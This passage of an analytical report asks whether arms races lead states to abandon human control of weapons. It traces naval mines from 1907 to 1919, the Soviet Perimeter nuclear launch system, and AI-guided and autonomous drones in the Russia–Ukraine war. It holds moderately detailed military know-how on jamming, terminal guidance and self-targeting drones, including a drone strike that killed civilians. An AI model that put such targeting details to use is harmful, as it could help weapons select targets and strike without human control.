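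The ban on mining enemy ports and coasts "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping" was almost worthless because, as Higgins pointed out, a navy only had to claim some other purpose. An admiral who mined a trading port could say he was hoping to catch a warship. France and Germany refused to accept even this article.

The article on older mines left a larger gap. States whose mines did not meet the new standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible". The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, proposed deadlines of one year for drifting mines and three for moored ones, but the vote (17 to 9, with ten abstentions) was again not enough to adopt them. Higgins thought that without a deadline this article in effect cancelled the ban on dangerous mines. Navies also did not have to announce danger zones unless "military exigencies" permitted.

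The Convention applied only if every state in a war was a party to it. Russia and Montenegro never signed, so once they joined the war in August 1914, the Convention did not strictly bind anyone. Satow had told the conference that the Convention left any belligerent free to lay moored mines on the high seas, and that Britain would not treat an act as lawful merely because the Convention did not forbid it.

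### Minelaying from 1914

Germany was the first of the two main naval rivals to lay mines. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, the converted ferry *Königin Luise* laid a minefield off the Suffolk coast. The British cruiser *Amphion* struck one of the mines the next morning and sank. In a statement on 23 August, reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), Britain accused Germany of scattering mines on ordinary trade routes in breach of the Hague rules. Britain said it had laid none so far but reserved "the utmost liberty of retaliatory action".

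Britain used that liberty within six weeks. At the beginning of October the Admiralty announced a British minefield in the southern North Sea and gave German minelaying as the reason. Mines were already harming neutral countries. In September Italy, then neutral, protested to Austria after reports that drifting Austrian mines in the Adriatic had destroyed several Italian fishing boats.

Britain also copied Germany's methods. German submarines had shown how much trouble a few mines could cause in a channel that sweepers had just cleared, so the Royal Navy began converting its own submarines into minelayers. The first one hit a German mine and sank on its second mission. British minelayers laid only 1,782 mines in the German Bight in 1916, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-access for Sea Control*, but Germany then had to escort its submarines through swept channels.

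### The North Sea barrage of 1918

The Allies had far more surface warships than Germany but could not stop its submarines. Merchant shipping losses reached 800,000 tons a month in April 1917. According to the US Navy Department's official history, *The Northern Barrage and Other Mining Activities* (1920), losses like those of early 1917 would have given Germany victory within a year. That April, days after the United States entered the war, American officers proposed closing the North Sea with a barrier of mines from Scotland to Norway. The US Navy had about 5,000 mines at the time.

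The British repeatedly rejected the idea on practical grounds, mainly that so long a line would need more patrol ships than anyone could spare or protect. They gave in during the autumn of 1917, partly because the Americans had developed a mine suited for use against submarines and partly to keep an ally happy.

By the armistice in November 1918, the two navies had laid 70,263 mines, 56,611 of them American. The barrage was about 230 miles long and 25 miles wide, with mines as deep as 240 feet. Its designers estimated that a vessel on or near the surface had a one-in-three chance of crossing the American portion, and that a deeply submerged submarine had a two-in-three chance.

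The Allies first planned to keep more human control over the two end sections of the barrage. They would lay only deep mines there, and patrol vessels would guard the surface, where their crews could tell a submarine from a Norwegian trawler. But the patrol vessels were needed elsewhere, so the Allies laid mines dangerous to surface ships in both sections. This shortage of crews and ships had the same effect as the shortage of drone operators described earlier.

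They also gave up some of the control in advance. On 7 September 1918 the Americans mined the western section without telling neutral governments. They had first sent a convoy across it so that the Germans would think it safe. A German submarine sank there the next day.

The barrage sank few submarines for the effort it took. The official history counted six, but Martin (2017), in his introduction to *The Northern Barrage and Other Mining Activities*, thinks it overstated the barrage's importance. He cites a German estimate of two losses and a historian's count of six or perhaps seven. Even seven would mean more than 10,000 mines per submarine. The barrage may also have frightened crews and delayed voyages, and it was unfinished when the war ended. Clearing it took the US Navy another eleven months, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attacking the U-Boat*. Ships were still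 being warned about stray mines in 1921.

### Were the weaker navies the ones that gave up control?

The debate over mines partly supports the claim that arms races push states to give up human control of weapons. Siegel and Castiglia both said that mines with few restrictions mattered most to the side with fewer ships. Germany had one of the world's largest navies in 1907 and was weak only in comparison with Britain, which fits the idea that a state reacts to the gap with its rival. Siegel's example of a distant blockade also points to a practical limit on human control, since mines controlled by wire from the shore could not be used twenty miles out.

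Japan mined the channels at Port Arthur although it had the upper hand there. Mines were cheap and effective, so even a winning navy could want them. Colombia and China, which were far weaker at sea than Germany, asked for strict limits because they expected to suffer from mines more often than they used them. Weakness at sea seems to have made a state want looser rules only when it planned to fight a stronger fleet.

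The stronger side did follow. The clearest evidence is Britain, which had proposed the strictest rules but dropped its restraint between August and October 1914, within two months of Germany's first minefield. The barrage is weaker evidence, because it was a response to submarines and the country that pushed for it did not lack money or industry. It does show that a coalition with overwhelming surface strength will use weapons without human control where it feels helpless, in this case underwater.

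The stronger side later supported limits again. In January 1919 Benson, who had supported an aggressive campaign against the submarines, said that barriers on the high seas infringed neutral rights. He proposed banning moored mines outside territorial waters and allowing crews to drop drifting mines only against a ship that they could see and had recognised as an enemy. The rule on drifting mines would have restored a human decision to each use. He also noted that the United States had no special need for minefields far from its own coast, so the ban on moored mines would have done little to limit his navy. He listed seven powers that had ratified the 1907 Convention and did not appear to have been hampered by it. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, reached a similar conclusion after the Second World War.

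### Where the comparison fails

A contact mine does not search for targets and explodes only when something heavy touches it. War on the Rocks uses the phrase "weapons that wait" for mines. People choose where to lay them, and an officer who mines the entrance to a naval base has a fair idea of which ships will hit them. An autonomous drone may travel to its target and distinguish it from other objects, possibly without anyone on its own side having seen the target. The American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover mines.

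Mines and drones also pose different dangers. Good recognition software might keep a drone from attacking a fishing boat that a mine would sink, and a drone's battery runs out in minutes or hours, while mines from 1904 were still drifting in 1907. But a navy can publish the position of a minefield and mark a safe channel through it, and such warnings protect people much less from a weapon that moves.

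Minefields are also harder to change in secret than drones. The United States needed more than a year and a network of factories to go from 5,000 mines to the North Sea barrage, and the Germans probably learned how the American mine worked soon after the first ones washed ashore in Norway in July 1918. A captured drone would reveal less, because two drones with the same hardware can run on different settings.

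## The Soviet Perimeter system and automated nuclear launch

From the 1970s, Soviet engineers worked on Perimeter, a system that came close to automating the launch of a nuclear arsenal. Its purpose was to get a launch order to the country's missiles after a first strike had killed the people authorized to give one. Planners had chosen the targets beforehand, so Perimeter was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but it raised the question of whether a machine or a person would decide to launch.

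### The fear of losing the leadership first

Soviet leaders did not feel safe even when their country had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009). Their paper, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarises interviews that an American defence contractor held with former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War. Almost all of those officials had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first.

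Soviet leaders worried that they would have less warning of a nuclear attack than the United States. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that Moscow would have confirmation of an American attack from both satellites and radars only 10 to 17 minutes before the first warhead landed, while Washington would have 20 to 25 minutes. The calculation is for Russia after 1991, but the geography was much the same before. Russian radars are close to the likely targets, and missiles from American submarines can arrive in 15 minutes or less.

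American Pershing II missiles in West Germany threatened to shorten the time further. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Carter had signed a directive that put the Soviet political leadership on the target list, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser, thought the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles, according to *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the contractor's report on the interviews.

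The Pershings cannot have been the original reason for Perimeter, because they arrived in late 1983, when the Soviet Union had already been working on command rockets for years. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general responsible for the control systems of the Soviet rocket forces, said that a system that could order launches dated from 1977. He called it "similar but better" than American flying command posts, which he believed could activate launches with a recording of the president's voice. So the Soviet side thought it was catching up with something the Americans already had.

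Sources disagree about whether the missiles themselves would have survived an attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that Soviet planners in the 1970s were fairly confident that many would, if the launch order could reach them. On this view, the weak point was the chain of command. But Viktor Surikov, who worked on Soviet missile systems for more than thirty years, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed leaders trusted neither the missiles nor the communications to survive, and that the basic Soviet plan was therefore to strike first if an attack looked imminent.

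### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime the Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The top leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. The General Secretary almost certainly could not send this command alone, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably had to take part.

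The same command could bring Perimeter into play. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article that revealed the system to the American public, describes the machinery, and Hoffman and Podvig describe the conditions for using it. Put together, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, or on warning of an attack, the leadership switched Perimeter on. The message contained part of the codes that otherwise stopped lower ranks from launching without authority.
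2. Instruments checked whether communications with the General Staff had broken off and whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. The interviews mention sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and air pressure.
3. Three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground, outside Moscow, went through a checklist. Was the system on? Had all contact with the leadership stopped? Were there signs of nuclear strikes? If the answer to each was yes, they had the authority to launch.
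4. A buried antenna sent the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which launched automatically.
5. The command rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. Nuclear missiles that had survived the attack then fired without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off for a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them. Perimeter went on combat duty the next year, according to an article by Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012).

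Perimeter thus removed many people from the launch, since crews in the silos no longer had to turn a key. But it also took pressure off the leaders. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If Perimeter had been in service, a leader who believed such an alarm could have switched it on and waited to see whether any missiles exploded. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch within minutes or lose the chance.

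The conditions might be met by mistake. In one paper, RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack from this system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Suppose the leadership switches Perimeter on during a conventional war, bombing cuts the lines to Moscow, and one nuclear weapon goes off by accident. The answer to all three questions on the checklist might then be yes, even though nobody has launched a nuclear attack.

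### The version without officers

The engineers also designed a trigger that needed no officers. Surikov told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his subordinates had worked out how the sensors could launch the command rockets by themselves if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary in charge of the arms industry approved the concept. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, probably as chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and according to Surikov the trigger "was never realized". Hoffman also says the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and dropped them as too risky. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, said work on such systems stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

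Surikov said that Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's advice, but Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that an automatic system was in place. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that it was not on and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

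Surikov seems the better witness on this point. He admitted that his superiors had rejected his own design. Korobushin was explaining to an American why Carter's directive would have been futile, and may have wanted the system to sound formidable. Both interviews survive only as summaries from notes. The best evidence is in Soviet documents that Podvig cites. They show that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode, which the leadership would activate in a period of threat after warning the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the command system never operated that way.

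It is harder to establish how much the duty officers decided. Hoffman describes them as a "human firewall", while Blair writes that a small team only carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. The accounts differ even though they share a source, Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had helped to perfect Perimeter and who spoke to Blair and later to Hoffman. Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom the officers had to decide.

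With the lines dead, officers in the sealed bunker would also have known hardly more than what the sensors detected. They could still have had doubts or refused to launch. According to a review of Hoffman's book in Kirkus Reviews, the military leaders who pushed for a computerised version worried that human operators might have "pangs of conscience". Asaro's standard for meaningful human control requires good information and time to deliberate. By that standard, the officers would have had little control, though more than an automatic trigger would have left to humans.

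Keeping a human crew in Perimeter was a small burden for the Soviet Union. It took only three or four people, and because they sat next to the instruments, an enemy could not cut them off by jamming. A few minutes' delay while they decided would not have mattered much either, since the system was designed for missiles that had already survived the attack. A mistaken launch, however, would have brought American retaliation down on Moscow. In the small game described earlier, *c* was enormous and the state that gave up control would have borne all of it. For an army short of drone pilots, *c* is smaller and the army would not bear all of it, so the Soviet decision is weak evidence of what such an army will do.

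The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret until after the Cold War, so it did not provoke an American copy. Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity, since a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. Hoffman could not establish the reason for it, but suspects that Soviet leaders feared the United States would target the system if it found out.

Russian officers disagree about whether Perimeter stayed in service. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel whose account the blog Russian Defense Policy summarises, wrote that it made decisions independently and that Russia took it off duty in 1995. General Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of the rocket forces from 1994 to 1996, has since said that it still works and that Russia has improved it. Yesin's account is probably more reliable because he was in office in 1995.

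### Authority delegated in advance

The United States responded to the same fear by giving some military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation, starting in the 1950s under President Dwight Eisenhower. Blair says the conditions for using this authority resembled Perimeter's, mainly a loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in force.

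The United States was ahead when it began to do this. The Soviet Union acquired its first missiles able to reach American territory only in the late 1950s, and had few of them. Evidently the stronger side also fears losing its leaders before they can give an order.

Delegating launch authority increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war, and any of them might misread the situation or act without good reason. But a commander may also hesitate, or notice something that no designer of an automated system thought of. The Soviet Union combined delegation and automation in Perimeter, leaving the decision to a few junior people and automating nearly everything around them.

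The Soviet tradition of tight central control may explain why the leadership did not simply delegate launch authority to generals. Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* describes such control as a core value of Russian political and military culture. That value did not lead the leadership to favour the automatic trigger, even though a machine follows its instructions. This may be because a machine that launches by mistake is also out of the leadership's control.

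### What nuclear states promise now

In practically every nuclear-armed country today, the head of state alone appears to have the authority to order a nuclear strike, according to a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Several governments have also promised to keep humans in control as militaries adopt AI. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026.

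| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, affirmed jointly with the United States (2024) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2022) |
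| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use, with Britain and the United States (2022) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea are not on the list. The US Congress adopted a version of the principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, and the Senate's 2026 defence bill also contains a nuclear clause.

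These promises differ in what they cover. The American one covers carrying out a decision as well as making it, so a system that fires missiles without their crews would be hard to reconcile with it. The joint statement by China and the United States covers only the decision. A government could argue that even the trigger Akhromeev rejected would comply, because a human leader would have decided to switch it on, even though nobody could stop the launch once the sensors reacted. The Russian wording allows the same argument, and in 2024 Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

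According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle of human control. A rival also could not easily check whether a bunker crew decides whether to launch or only follows a procedure.

### Would a weaker state automate?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises. They cite the Soviet system as a precedent and suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They concede that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational, but warn that AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively and that adversaries could manipulate it.

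The Soviet record partly supports Horowitz and colleagues' argument about insecure states. The Soviet Union felt inferior and designed an automatic trigger, which two senior officials approved. But it also had thousands of warheads, hardened silos and deep bunkers, so it needed automation less than the states they had in mind. If the leader of a state with only a few dozen missiles distrusts his own generals, he may not want to give them launch authority in advance, as the United States did.

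Such a state would also have a reason to announce what it had done, since a threat is more credible when it is automatic and nobody can have second thoughts. The Soviet officials who wanted to warn the adversary in a crisis reasoned the same way. The announcement would put pressure on the rival to hold back, but also to find and disable the system first, and the system might wrongly register an attack on it as the start of the war.

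## Ukraine and Russia: jamming, manpower and drones that guide themselves

Ukraine is short of soldiers everywhere, whereas the Soviet Union could easily spare three or four officers to sit beside its launch system. Since February 2022 Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion by Russia, which has more than three times its population, and its drone crews work under constant jamming. If a state that is behind gives up human control because it is hard to maintain, one would expect to see that in Ukraine.

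### Why Ukraine turned to drones

In October 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, spoke of Russia's "considerable superiority in personnel" and presented unmanned systems as Ukraine's answer, according to Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September*. Ukraine had also run short of artillery shells, most severely in the winter of 2023–24, when an American aid package was held up in Congress. Russia's industry is far larger, so it can scale up a new weapon quickly, as Military Times notes.

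Drones filled part of the gap because small firms could build them from commercial parts. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. By Syrskyi's count, Ukrainian drones struck 66,500 Russian targets in September 2025. A year later Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said they carried out over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, NDTV (2026) reports. Both men had reason to promote drones, and neither figure is a count of targets destroyed.

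Humans remained part of the decision to strike throughout. An FPV pilot usually watches the target until the last moment, which an artillery crew cannot do, so replacing shells with drones may have increased human control over individual strikes. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people were steering all of them remotely.

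But pilots are scarce too. The officers and officials Bondar interviewed called taking soldiers out of direct combat an existential necessity. They wanted as much autonomy as would help, with humans eventually deciding only whether to strike.

### How jamming cuts the link

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and one returning the video. A jammer drowns out both by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches its target, it usually gets further from its pilot and closer to the jammer, so the link tends to fail just when the pilot needs it most.

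According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers to protect valuable vehicles within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment to disrupt signals over a much wider area. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link to a drone may have a delay of two or three seconds, in which a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres.

Terminal guidance gets around these problems. Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9 was among the most widely used systems. A strike with it goes like this:

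1. The pilot unlocks the targeting function with a PIN code and flies towards the target area by video.
2. If jamming breaks up the signal on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot searches for a target and confirms it on the screen.
4. The pilot locks on. The software now follows the target in the camera picture and steers the drone into it.
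5. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot. If not, the drone carries on alone.

A drone that locks onto its target from 500 metres away can cross a 300-metre jamming bubble without its pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. A pilot with the call sign Professor picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

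The pilot chooses the target before the drone locks on, so the drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the link fails after the lock, the pilot can no longer stop the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. It takes 36 seconds from one kilometre, which CSIS gives as the average range for recognising targets in combat, and 72 seconds from two kilometres, the best case. As lock ranges grow, there is more time for a driver to get out and surrender, or for a bus to pull up alongside, when the link is lost and nobody can call the drone off.

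The software can also take over more of the search for targets. ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap, detects targets by itself and can recognise categories including tanks, infantry and civilian cars. Its maker wants drones that hunt for targets inside a set zone without any communication. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan that starts with terminal guidance and reaches automatic targeting in the third step. Eventually the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

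### What terminal guidance is worth

Bondar's interviewees said that 10 to 20 percent of ordinary FPV strikes succeed, compared with 70 to 80 percent of strikes with terminal guidance. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent without it.

The table shows what 100 hits would take at these rates, assuming a crew of four that launches ten drones a day. The crew size is within the range of three to six given earlier, but the pace is invented to make the rows comparable.

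| Type of strike | Hit rate | Drones for 100 hits | Person-days for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, low estimate | 10% | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ordinary pilot, high estimate | 20% | 500 | 200 |
| Highly skilled pilot, middle of range | 40% | 250 | 100 |
| Terminal guidance, low estimate | 70% | 143 | 57 |
| Terminal guidance, high estimate | 80% | 125 | 50 |

Raising the hit rate from 10 to 80 percent cuts the drones and crew time needed per hit by seven-eighths. The gain is much smaller for an army with excellent pilots, so terminal guidance matters most to one that has to rely on new pilots. Learning to use it takes between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS, while learning to fly manually takes many flight hours.

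Self-guidance can also make each hit cheaper. The Fourth Law says its module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. If the module adds 20 percent, a hit rate of 10 percent would only have to rise to 12 percent to cover the extra cost.

The hit rates come from soldiers and companies with a stake in the technology, although several independently agreed on the figures. A hit means only that the drone reached the vehicle, and perhaps not a vulnerable part of it.

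A test by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026 allows a rough check of Bondar's figures. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed with two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven passed. A module that hits 75 percent of the time would pass such a test about 84 percent of the time, which would give about six passes. At a true hit rate of 50 percent, six or more companies would pass only about one time in sixteen. The result therefore fits Bondar's figures, at least on a test range with no enemy fire. The ministry's account mentions no jamming.

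The ministry calls this its first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria. By then, units had been using such modules in combat for about two years. Testing that would normally come before fielding came after it, which is unsurprising for an army that needed weapons quickly. The test measured whether drones hit the right vehicle, but not whether they would avoid a wrong one. That gap matters less while a pilot chooses the target, but it would matter a great deal if software did.

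Terminal guidance spread more slowly than might be expected from its results. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In September 2026 the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, so they must still have been fairly uncommon then.

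Terminal guidance already provides most of the gain in accuracy while a human still chooses the target. Even if every drone hit when choosing its own target, 100 hits would take 100 drones, 25 to 43 fewer than with terminal guidance. Full autonomy would have to help Ukraine in other ways, by letting one person launch many drones at once or by sending drones to places where no pilot could get a picture.

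### The cable as an alternative

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio jammers cannot block them. The pilot sees the target until impact and can still turn the drone away. Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, according to Hindustan Times. In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026.

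Both answers to jamming keep a human in control, and the cable preserves more of that control than terminal guidance does. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, the cable can snag or break, and each drone still needs a skilled pilot for the whole flight. A cable gets around jamming but does little for an army short of people. That shortage is a bigger problem for Ukraine than for Russia, and Ukraine has pushed harder on onboard AI.

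### What Russia has fielded

Russia has nonetheless gone further than Ukraine in using drones that select their own targets. The V2U, a small attack drone, was the first to attract attention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russian forces had been using it in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of one that June. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) records the finding that the drone searched for and selected targets by itself in the Sumy region. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells to students and developers, with variants starting at $249.

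CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon in the V2U drone. It cites Ukrainian specialists' failure to find any parts for communicating with an operator, a computer powerful enough to run the software, and drones that appeared to pick targets independently and use visual markings to stay together. The missing parts prove that nobody was steering, but nobody steers a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates either. The camera and computer might be there only for navigation. The conclusion therefore depends on independent target selection, and the evidence for that is largely how the drones behaved.

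Investigators had better evidence after a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six cheap, fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they sent no radio signals. One exploded near people who were sheltering and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

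Most of what the public knows comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. Molniya drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia carried the Nvidia computer without encryption, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that specified what kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks. That code is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna. The experts work for one side in the war, but the reporters photographed the modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The investigation does not include the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

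That drone was less clearly an autonomous weapon than the headlines suggest. In Meduza's summary, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks the tanks, which a lawyer might compare to picking an aim point. Hindustan Times describes the drone as sent to an area without a designated target, to find something that matched a category in its training, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The American rule quoted earlier lets an operator select a specific group of targets but not a general class, and propane tanks are a general class unless the software could tell one station's tanks from another's.

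The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way, struck the wall and exploded below, so the software's choice of target did not directly cause the deaths. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered around the building. The case therefore illustrates the risk of giving up the power to steer and stop a drone more than the risk of machines mistaking people for propane tanks. People in the Russian military also chose to attack a petrol station in a city.

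Zaporizhzhia first responded with physical defences, which do not require copying the weapon. According to Tom's Hardware, the city now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and slanted plastic sheets surround its propane tanks so that the drones' software will not recognise them.

Ukrainian investigators have also reported the same Nvidia computer in an upgraded version of the Shahed long-range drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. The computer alone does not show who or what chooses the target. The maker of the Lancet, a widely used Russian loitering munition, claims improved target recognition, and an operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over for the final approach. But when Ukrainian specialists looked at footage of one celebrated Lancet strike, on a fast naval drone, they told CSIS that the flight path looked like that of a human-piloted drone. Another Russian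 company, Kronshtadt, promoted drone swarms from 2021 onwards, but there is no public evidence that any reached the front.

### How fast each side copied the other

CSIS found that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that good encryption slows the copying of its software. Ukraine encrypts its software for this reason. The Russian modules in Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so Ukrainian engineers could easily study them.

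Russia lets others experiment and then mass-produces what works. The Molniya began as a garage project by civilian engineers and volunteers, and the state provided money and standard designs once the drone had proved itself in combat. Both armies can buy the parts they need from the same suppliers. According to CSIS's study, more than half of the AI-relevant parts in captured Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, and less than 9 percent came from China.

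Terminal guidance spread to both armies within about two years. Ukraine may have been first to use drones that choose their own targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his firm sent ten quadcopters to the Russian lines near Bakhmut in 2024, in what he called "Terminator Mode". They had no video feed or other link, and were set to attack whatever they found in a certain area. Operators later flew in other drones to look and found that the strike had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The claim rests on his word. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company did not repeat the trial.

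The V2U entered combat within about a year of this trial, but there is no evidence that Russia was copying it, and New Scientist did not report the trial until 2026. A simpler explanation is that both armies faced the same jamming and had access to the same cheap computers. This race differs slightly from the one in the four-step argument, where a state gives up control because its rival has. Here each side was mainly trying to beat the other's jammers, which were there to stop drones with human pilots.

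Russia is also hard to describe as behind, since it has more soldiers and more industry than Ukraine. By mid-2026, though, it may have been behind in strike weapons. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) quotes a specialist who thinks that Ukraine's new interceptor drones have put Russia at a net disadvantage in these weapons for the first time in the war. That could explain the autonomous Molniya flights, which began in May, but not the V2U, which entered service more than a year earlier, when Russia was still ahead. An army may give up human control because a particular weapon has stopped reaching its targets, even if it is not losing overall.

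### How much full autonomy there is in late 2026

In early 2025 CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield and attributed this mainly to immature technology, not to a decision to hold back. That June the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described machine learning in new drone variants as a step towards fully AI-driven drones. Some drones have since become fully autonomous, but most strikes still begin with a person choosing a target.

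| System | Last human decision | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance (both sides) | Pilot selects the target and locks on | Routine use |
| Fibre-optic drones | Pilot steers until impact | In use at scale |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Accounts differ | More than 10,000 used in three months |
| V2U (Russia) | Launch | In combat since February 2025, numbers unknown |
| Molniya with onboard targeting (Russia) | Launch towards a chosen place | Trials in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |
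| Self-targeting system in Crimea (Ukraine) | Launch | Trials |
| "Terminator Mode" quadcopters (Ukraine) | Launch | One reported trial, in 2024 |
| Ground robots (Ukraine) | Operator, in almost all cases | Over 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026 |
| Humanoid robots (Ukraine) | Undecided | Plan |

The Hornet is the hardest drone to classify and, because so many have been used, the most important. It is an American-designed attack drone with a range of about 200 kilometres, which American marines tested in California in July 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, writes that it uses AI for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that such drones home in on targets semi-autonomously. If the first description is literally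 true, Ukraine has used autonomous weapons on a larger scale than Russia. If an operator confirms each target, the Hornet is a longer-range version of what Professor was flying. Neither description establishes whether a person or the software makes the final decision to attack, and this may depend on a setting.

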